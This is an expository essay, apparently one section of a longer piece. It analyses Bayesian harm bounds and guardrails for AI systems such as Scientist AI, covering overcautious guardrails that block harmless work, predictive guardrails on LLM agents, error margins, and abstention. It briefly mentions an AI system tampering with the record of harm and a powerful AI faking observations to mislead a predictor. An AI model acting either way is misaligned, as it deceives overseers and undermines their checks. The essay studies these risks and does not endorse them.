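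The argument doesn't depend on the question x, so if the list contains the true theory, the bound holds for all questions at once. A question's novelty alone therefore can't make an exact bound fail.

This also protects against the optimizer's curse. Suppose governments compare 20 aerosol designs and choose the one with the lowest bound. If the true theory is on the list, every design's bound is at least as high as its true risk, including the chosen one's. But if the true theory is missing from the list, the bounds on many questions can be too low at the same time.

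### How novelty raises the bound

On a novel question the plausible theories disagree, so the highest probability among them can be far above the average. In the opening section's monsoon example, a theory ten bits longer than its rival gave the monsoon a 90% chance of failing, but the posterior average was only about 1.1% because the longer theory had a weight of about one in 1,000. To limit the bound's chance of failing to 5% if the longer theory is true, the governments need an α below 0.00005. The longer theory is then on the list, so the bound is 90%.

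If trials are possible, they can bring the bound down again. Suppose the regulator can test the technology in isolated places, where theory C predicts a 30% chance of an accident each time. Removing C from the list takes two trials without an accident at α = 0.01, nine at α = 0.001, and 17 at α = 0.00005. The number grows slowly as α shrinks because each trial without an accident multiplies C's weight by about 0.7.

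Cohen and colleagues give an example of how little help a cautious imitator can need when situations repeat. Their imitator replaced a human travel agent and had to learn how she chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million theories of how she chose and used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. When its theories disagreed, it sometimes passed the request to her. Over 20 runs, it did this an average of about 490 times per run, or for roughly 4% of requests, and no client ever quit.

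The governments in the aerosol example can't hold 17 trials. They could run small experiments, but a theory in which the danger appears only after several years of injection would predict no unusual results.

The problem gets much worse if the list of theories is as broad as Scientist AI's. Suppose the full truth takes 1,000 bits to write down, or about 125 characters. Halving the weight for each bit gives it a prior weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹, and the theorem requires a still smaller α. Adding the clause "but if anyone injects sulphate for more than three years, the monsoon fails for good" to the true theory takes fewer than 700 more bits. No observation counts against the clause, because nobody has injected sulphate for that long. If the true theory has most of the posterior weight, the version with the clause stays on the list, and the bound is close to 1.

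Somebody could write a similar clause for almost any untried action, however harmless. Another clause could make disaster follow from a decision not to cool the planet, so the bound for that decision would also be close to 1. Both options would then fail the same check, and the governments would not learn which is safer.

Familiar actions are not entirely safe from such clauses, because a clause can specify that disaster will strike the next time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) measures how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history so far and stops at exactly that moment. "The first time anybody does this" is a short rule. After a million repetitions, the rule also has to contain the number, which takes about 20 to 30 more bits. Those extra bits can be enough to remove the clause at an α of 0.00001, but they make almost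 no difference at 10⁻³⁰¹.

Developers would probably choose a larger α than the theorem permits, giving up the guarantee so that the bound sometimes allows an action. An experiment with a simple game shows what they would gain and lose.

### The exploding bandit

In this field, a bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. Bengio and colleagues used one with 10 arms. Each arm had a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden list marked each feature as rewarded or not. An arm's average reward was the number of its rewarded features, and each play added random noise. The agent treated each of the 1,024 possible lists as a theory and gave them equal prior weights. It played up to 25 times per episode and favoured arms it expected to give high rewards.

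If a single reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. This put profit in conflict with safety, since the best arms were the most likely to explode. Before each play, a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold, C. If it removed all ten, the episode also ended. Over 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues compared four ways of estimating that chance:

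- the cautious theory from Proposition 3.3, although the game doesn't meet that proposition's assumptions
- the highest probability on the list from Proposition 4.5, for several values of α
- the posterior average
- the true probability, which a real guardrail couldn't know.

At a threshold of C = 0.1, many episodes ended in an explosion even when the guardrail used the true probability. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would blow itself up about 93% of the time. Because the threshold applies to each action, a government that makes many decisions needs a threshold much lower than the total risk it would accept.

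With α close to 0, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little, even with a lenient threshold. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as strict. With α close to 1, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the highest values of α reduced it because too many episodes ended early. At intermediate values, the results resembled those of the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The cautious method therefore had no clear advantage over simple averaging, except where it was so strict that the agent could do very little.

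These results follow from the rule for the list. Each theory's prior weight was 1/1,024, so limiting the chance of failure to 5% requires an α below 0.00005, and an α above about 0.001 gives no guarantee. All the theories had the same weight at the start of an episode, and in that case the rule keeps only the first 1/α theories. With α = 0.05, the list would contain 20 of the 1,024, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. With an α small enough for the guarantee, it would contain all of them, including the theory that every feature pays, which makes most arms look likely to explode.

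Bengio and colleagues also tested the bound with an agent that chose arms at random, and they let the game continue after explosions. For large α, the bound was at least as high as the true probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But among arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, the bound was usually below 50% when α was large. The good overall result came from the less dangerous arms. A developer who checked only how often the bound held overall would have missed this, for the same reason that an average loss hides errors on rare questions.

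The game was also a very favourable test, because the true theory was always among the 1,024, the computer could calculate the posterior exactly, and explosions made it clear whether harm had happened. The drawbacks of caution in the experiment therefore can't come from a flawed predictor.

### Attempts to limit overcaution

Bengio's summary of the paper for general readers, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, puts overcaution first among the open problems. The aim is a bound that is neither too low nor far too high, but nobody has yet proved a limit on how much it can overestimate the probability of harm.

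Cohen and Hutter (2020) met the same difficulty in earlier work on cautious agents. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, they designed an agent that takes its most probable world-models until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and then plans for the worst of them. In the three-theory example, a 95% share would include A and B and leave out C, as α = 0.05 did. They write that this pessimism is meant to discourage novelty, and cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their remedy is to let a mentor, either a person or a trusted system, sometimes choose the action for the agent. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

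The 2024 paper also suggests a mentor for its guardrail, to demonstrate harmless actions. In the most recent version of the idea, by Ebtekar and Cohen, the agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, a very large loss. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose, hence the "golden handcuffs" in the paper's title. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward drops to −1 or below. If L is 1,999, a one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck at the worst reward forever is enough to trigger the handover.

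They concede that the agent doesn't distinguish between good and bad novelty, so some harmless actions remain out of its reach, including any that take more skill than its mentors have. Better mentors would help if someone could establish that they were safe. The aerosol programme poses a more basic difficulty because no mentor has ever run one. A mentor could show that many related actions, such as releasing a few tonnes from a balloon, are harmless, but the bound on harm from the ten-year programme would stay high.

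Bengio and colleagues would also like to derive bounds from partial theories, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong. A partial theory needs fewer bits than a theory of everything in the data, so its prior weight would be larger, and a larger α might be enough. They leave the mathematics to future work.

The 2026 guardrail for Scientist AI uses the network's own estimate of harm instead of a cautious theory. This avoids most of the overcaution, but Bengio and colleagues state the guardrail's safety relative to the posterior, so they no longer claim to bound the true probability of harm.

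### What the bound assumes

The theories must form a countable set, meaning that they can be listed one after another, as all computer programs can. A set with one theory for every number between 0 and 1 would not qualify, because those numbers can't be listed and almost all of the theories would have a weight of zero.

The bound is guaranteed only if the true theory is in the set. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that gives heads a probability above one half and another that gives tails the same advantage. Suppose the favoured side gets 60% in each theory, and tails means harm. The posterior swings back and forth between the two theories for ever. Whenever it has swung far enough towards the theory that favours heads, only that theory is on the list, and the bound is 40% although the true probability of harm is 50%. Developers can reduce this danger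 by including more theories, since an extra false theory on the list can only raise the bound. But the prior then has to spread its weight over more theories, which calls for a smaller α and makes overcaution worse.

The harm bounds require exact posterior weights. In a forum post with the same title as the paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author describes the work as mathematics plus some toy experiments and agrees that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. According to the paper, approximating the list of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. A trained network would get both somewhat wrong, and the next section deals with those errors.

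The record of harm must also be correct. Take two theories that agree about everything except the meaning of H = 1. In one, it means that a famine has happened. In the other, it means that official statistics show a famine. As long as the statistics are accurate, no data can separate the theories, and their relative weights stay at their prior values. If a famine follows a failed monsoon and the government hides it, the data favour the theory about statistics, and the theory about famines loses weight, perhaps a great deal. The bound may then limit only the probability of a reported famine.

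Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. With a small enough α, the list almost certainly contains both theories until the first time the record fails. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the record as harm, a guardrail could block an AI system's first attempt to tamper with it. It would not stop a government from falsifying the statistics itself.

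## Using harm bounds when a trained network computes them

An exact harm bound covers every question at once, so a new question cannot make it fail. That guarantee no longer holds when a trained network computes the bound, because the network has to produce new numbers for each question and may have barely practised the one it is given.

In the example with three theories, the exact bound at α = 0.01 was 0.3, which came from theory C. A network could mistakenly compute a lower bound in two ways. It might give C a weight of 0.005 instead of 0.02, which would remove C from the list and lower the bound to 0.001. Or it might get the weight right but estimate the chance of harm under C as 0.003 instead of 0.3, which would lower the bound to 0.003.

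Developers can guard against the first error with a smaller α. At α = 0.001, C stays on the list even with a weight of 0.005. A smaller α doesn't help with the second error, which is the one that novelty makes more likely. A theory might specify how droplets grow and how oceans lose heat, but the network still has to work out what follows for the monsoon in year ten, and it may get this wrong if it has never practised it.

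Taking the highest estimate gives some protection against underestimating harm. Suppose ten plausible theories all put the chance of harm at 1%, and the network's estimate for each is as likely to be too low as too high. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate is below 1% only about once in 1,000 times. If the network makes the same error under all ten theories, the highest estimate is below 1% half the time. Shared errors seem more likely on a novel question, since it is unfamiliar under every theory.

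### A margin for the network's error

The usual correction is to add a margin to the network's output. In Claim 4.18 of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suppose that the output is within some distance m of the posterior with probability above 1 − β. With that probability,

Pₙ(y | x) ≤ Q(y | x) + m.

If the network outputs 4% and m is two percentage points, the posterior could be as high as 6%, so a government with a limit of 5% should refuse. It could approve only if the output were 3% or less.

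In the aerosol example, the network output 4% and the posterior was 25%, so the margin m would have to be 21 points. No programme could then pass a 5% limit, because even an output of zero would exceed it once the margin was added. A margin in percentage points is useful only if it is smaller than the limit. The regulator with a limit of 0.001 would need a network accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point on that question.

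Measuring the margin in odds makes more sense. A 4% probability is odds of 1 to 24, and 25% is 1 to 3, so the network's odds were too low by a factor of eight. With that margin, the government could approve any programme with an output below about 0.65%. The guardrail in the 2026 paper already works with log odds, and Bengio and colleagues advise choosing a conservative threshold to allow for estimation error.

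They leave the question of how to measure the error to future work. Developers could measure it on problems small enough to solve exactly, such as the exploding bandit with its 1,024 theories. Suppose the network is within one point of the posterior on 99% of 10,000 test questions. Then m is one point and β is 1%. But β is a share of the test questions, so, as with epistemic caution, if few of them are novel, the network could be badly wrong on every novel one without changing β much. A question's novelty is a reason to expect a larger error, but the test doesn't measure how much larger.

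There are at least three ways to look for the error on the question itself. One is to train several networks and see whether they disagree. This would not have worked for Hurricane Lee, because the five weather networks trained without strong storms had the same gap in their data and all made the same mistake.

Another check is to ask the network about its own answer. "The posterior for this question is below 5%" is a mathematical statement whose truth the prior and the data determine, so the network can assign it a probability. If the network outputs 4% for the monsoon but gives only a 55% chance that the posterior is below 5%, nobody should rely on the 4%. However, the network has probably practised this second question no more than the first.

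The third check is to compare the direct answer with one reached through intermediate statements. If the direct answer is 4% and the average over 1,000 chains of reasoning is 20%, at least one of these estimates is wrong. This is probably the most useful check, because the network may have practised the steps even if it has never practised the whole question. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the same network supplies the probabilities for both answers.

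A margin matters less if the network tends to overestimate harm on unpractised questions. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can start training with outputs near 50%, so that an untrained network overestimates the probability of most harms. But training on other questions also changes the answers to unpractised ones, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. If most of the harms it practises on are improbable, it may learn to give a low probability whenever a question looks like it is about harm. The cyclone networks made a similar mistake when their forecasts stayed within the range of storms they were trained on.

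### What the safety theorem covers

Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous network, without requiring the network's error on any given question to be small.

A network is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible networks into groups with about the same training loss, which means that the networks in a group are about equally far from the posterior overall. The theorem is then

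chance of a dangerous network ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines. The main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a network for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards dangerous ones. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In the chatbot example, there are 10,000 errors, one for each of 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users.

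The tiny share in that example assumes that the errors are independent. The theorem holds without this assumption, but the size of R depends heavily on it. Suppose one network in 1,000 underestimates how harmful it is for lonely people to depend on a chatbot, and this one error makes all 10,000 turns look safe to it. Then the share of dangerous networks is at least one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that dangerous networks would be less rare if the errors that lead to harm barely affected the training loss.

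Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous networks among many networks with a similar loss. If the search found many dangerous ones, R could not be small, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

### When one error is enough

The theorem is meant for harms that require many errors or very large ones. It doesn't cover a single honest mistake that could lead a government to approve an unprecedented technology.

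A network is much more likely to make a large error on one given question than on thousands. Suppose that networks with the same overall loss differ only in how their errors are randomly scattered over the questions. On any given question, about one network in 740 then has an error in the dangerous direction that is more than three times the typical size. The share of networks with errors averaging that size on 10,000 given questions is below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰. If errors on novel questions are typically three times as large as on others, about one network in six has a dangerous error that large on a given novel question.

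However, a real approval would rarely depend on one answer. The governments would ask about drought, heat and an early end to the programme, probably in several wordings, and they could ask again each year. Several answers would then have to be too low for a harmful programme to go ahead. This would be a strong safeguard if the errors were independent, but a network that misjudges how the ocean responds to long dimming will probably do so in every wording and at every review until measurements show that it was wrong. Yearly reviews help most with harms that build up slowly and visibly.

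The theorem therefore gives some reassurance that the network is not working towards a harmful outcome over thousands of answers. A government making a single decision about something new mainly needs an accurate answer, and for that it has to rely on the margin and on what the network practised.

### A guaranteed share of practice

Requirement 5.17 of Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper reserves a minimum share of training weight for safety questions. That share has to cover the guardrail's questions about a harm that developers specify in advance.

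Such practice is possible because the network's target is the posterior. A weather model learns by comparing its forecasts with the weather that followed, but nobody can check a forecast about an aerosol programme this way before the programme happens. The prior and the existing data already fix the posterior for that question, so the network can practise it as often as developers like. They can't look up the right answer, so training still relies on finding inconsistencies, which can miss the error when all the answers are too low.

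The requirement does limit how many safety questions the network can get badly wrong. Suppose safety questions have 10% of the weight and the network's average loss is within 0.0001 nats of the minimum. Its average excess loss on safety questions is then at most 0.001 nats. An output of 0.0001 where the posterior is 0.01 adds about 0.036 nats of expected loss, so errors of that size can affect at most about 3% of the safety questions by weight, though that 3% could include every question about an unprecedented technology.

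The requirement also covers only the harm that developers thought to specify. If they specified a failed monsoon, the network might get little practice on what the programme would do to the ozone layer. The definition includes every question whose answer, if released, could change the probability of the harm. In principle, this covers the chemist's question about how long sulphate stays aloft, but to include it developers would have to know in advance that a government was going to rely on the answer.

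### Predictive guardrails in current AI agents

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, already have guardrails that predict the consequences of each action. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these predictions are in digital office work with rules about access and privacy, and in simulated household chores. The predictor was a language model that judged whether a proposed action, or a later one, would break a safety rule.

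In one study, seven predictors were tested on recorded tasks, up to six actions ahead for office work and three for chores. Several had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. This can easily happen when most actions are safe. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a predictor catches ten of them with no false alarms, its accuracy is 96%, but it has missed 40 of the 50 risks. Several predictors also became much worse at catching risks beyond the first action, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed, though some improved again at later steps.

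Zhao and colleagues then let the predictor block actions by four different agents. This table compares each agent without predictions and with the blocking guardrail. Higher is better in every column.

| Agent | Safety score, office work | Task completion, office work | Chores finished with confirmed safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
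| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made office work safer for all four agents, although two of them completed noticeably less of it. For chores, it helped only one agent. Using the guardrail also meant processing about six times as much text for office work and three times as much for chores. When the agents could choose whether to consult the predictor, the office safety score fell for two of them.

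The safety gains didn't always depend on the predictions being right. With the Qwen agent, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's explanations with irrelevant text, and the safety score rose by a further 3.5 points while task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the risk judgements, the safety score reached 90.1 but task completion dropped to 13.7, probably because the guardrail blocked most of the harmless work. A guardrail can therefore score well on safety just by stopping the agent from doing much, as the strictest guardrails did in the exploding bandit.

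They also replaced the predictions with a trial run of each action in a separate copy of the environment, which gave the agent the immediate result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and the agent still broke rules later in its tasks.

These predictors were ordinary language models, not trained to match a posterior. The tasks were routine, so the results aren't direct evidence about catastrophes. They do show that a predictor can be accurate overall and still miss the risks it was installed to catch, even a few steps ahead in familiar settings.

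### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every bound rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 0.000001. There is a 0.001 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 0.01 chance of disaster if it is. Then

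P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011.

This total is 11 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If better calculations reduced the reported figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

A 0.001 chance of a serious flaw may well be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where people have strong reasons to be careful, 1% to 2% of drug doses involve an error.

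The theory, the model or the calculation can be flawed. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They knew the relevant physics and knew the stakes were high.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had put the chance that an earlier American collider would cause a disaster involving "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers noticed that the safety case relied on the Earth's survival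 without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk. If Thomas is right that survival is good evidence of safety, the original argument may have needed less correction than they thought.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create dangerous black holes. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against the danger. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, yet the Earth has survived. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

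Ord and colleagues thought this was a good way to build a case, because the later arguments apply if the earlier ones fail. They still asked how low the probability of disaster had to be for the risk to be acceptable. If the limit was 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

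That last probability is the weak point of their method, because nobody knows how to estimate it. A physicist could reply that thousands of new kinds of experiment have been harmless. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 of them would support a chance below 0.1%, which meets the condition, but only if they were comparable to a collider at record energies. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but this adds little, because Ord and colleagues also thought a disaster was very improbable.

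The formula is most useful for challenging extremely small risk estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. For the overall risk to be that low, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable.

Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. That reply doesn't apply to an aerosol programme, which has plausible mechanisms for harm.

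A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, but two arguments that share an assumption can both fail if that assumption is false.

The same formula applies to a harm bound. Suppose the regulator has a bound of 0.001 with a 5% chance of failure, the level used in the earlier examples, and harm follows in 10% of the cases where it fails. The total risk could then be about

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.006,

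or six times the bound. To rely on a bound of 0.001, the regulator would need a much smaller chance of failure, and therefore a smaller α, which makes the bound more cautious.

For the aerosol programme, the network's error is likely to matter more than a mistake in the mathematics. Suppose the network gives a bound of 2%, including a margin for error, but the true risk is 25% whenever its error exceeds that margin. The overall risk is then below 5% only if the chance of so large an error is below about 13%. That might be easy to establish for a familiar question, but nobody has a good way to measure the chance of such an error for this one.

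### Refusing to answer

If the error may be too large, the system can abstain. Bengio and colleagues recommend this for safety-critical uses when uncertainty is large.

Abstaining loses less than it seems when the network's answer would be poor. In the earlier example, a study that was wrong 10% of the time had no value to the regulator. If the network can't do better than that, withholding its answer loses nothing and protects regulators who might have trusted it.

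Yet most refusals would be on the questions where good answers are worth most. Suppose a system receives 990 familiar questions and ten novel ones. Good answers to the familiar questions are worth 0.01 each, because they seldom change a decision, and good answers to the novel ones are worth 0.89 each, as a perfect answer was to the regulator. If the system refuses eight of the novel questions, it still answers 99.2% of all the questions but gives up about 38% of the possible value. A developer who reported only the share of questions answered would make the system look far more useful than it is.

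Refusal also isn't always safe. Bengio and colleagues state that their guardrail assumes that withholding an answer leads to inaction and that inaction is the cautious choice. When inaction isn't cautious, they write, the threshold needs a separate analysis. Suppose that doing nothing about warming has a 6% chance of causing a famine, and an aerosol programme has an estimated 3% chance, with a plausible range of 1% to 8%. A guardrail that blocks anything whose range extends above 5% would block the programme and leave the governments with the 6% risk. To avoid this, the governments would have to ask the same question about both options and compare the answers. The risk of doing nothing may also be hard to estimate, since the planet has not been this warm before in the time people have kept records.

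The 2025 plan for Scientist AI also suggests refusing questions whose premise is very improbable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a reason for caution. A predictor given an astonishing observation has to infer what caused it, and the cause it infers may be one the user never had in mind. The paper's example is a powerful AI system that fakes the observation. Suppose the event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening by ordinary means and a one-in-100,000 chance of being faked. Given the observation, a fake is about ten times as likely as the real event, so the prediction will mostly describe what happens after a fake.

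A similar problem could affect the monsoon question without any deception. Governments would be most likely to start a programme next month if a heatwave had just killed many people. A predictor told only that the programme started next month might therefore give a high chance of a failed harvest, partly because of the heat. The governments can avoid this by asking what would happen if they started the programme, whatever the reason. The 2026 design treats the release of its own predictions in the same way.

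A rule against improbable premises would often block the wrong questions. Once governments are seriously considering a programme, the premise that they start one isn't very improbable. But the premise that they inject a particular tonnage at particular latitudes for exactly ten years might have a chance of one in 100,000, because so many other designs are possible. The rule could then allow a vague question about "a large programme" and block the precise one that the governments need to ask. It would work better if the cutoff depended only on the probability that anybody starts a programme of any design.
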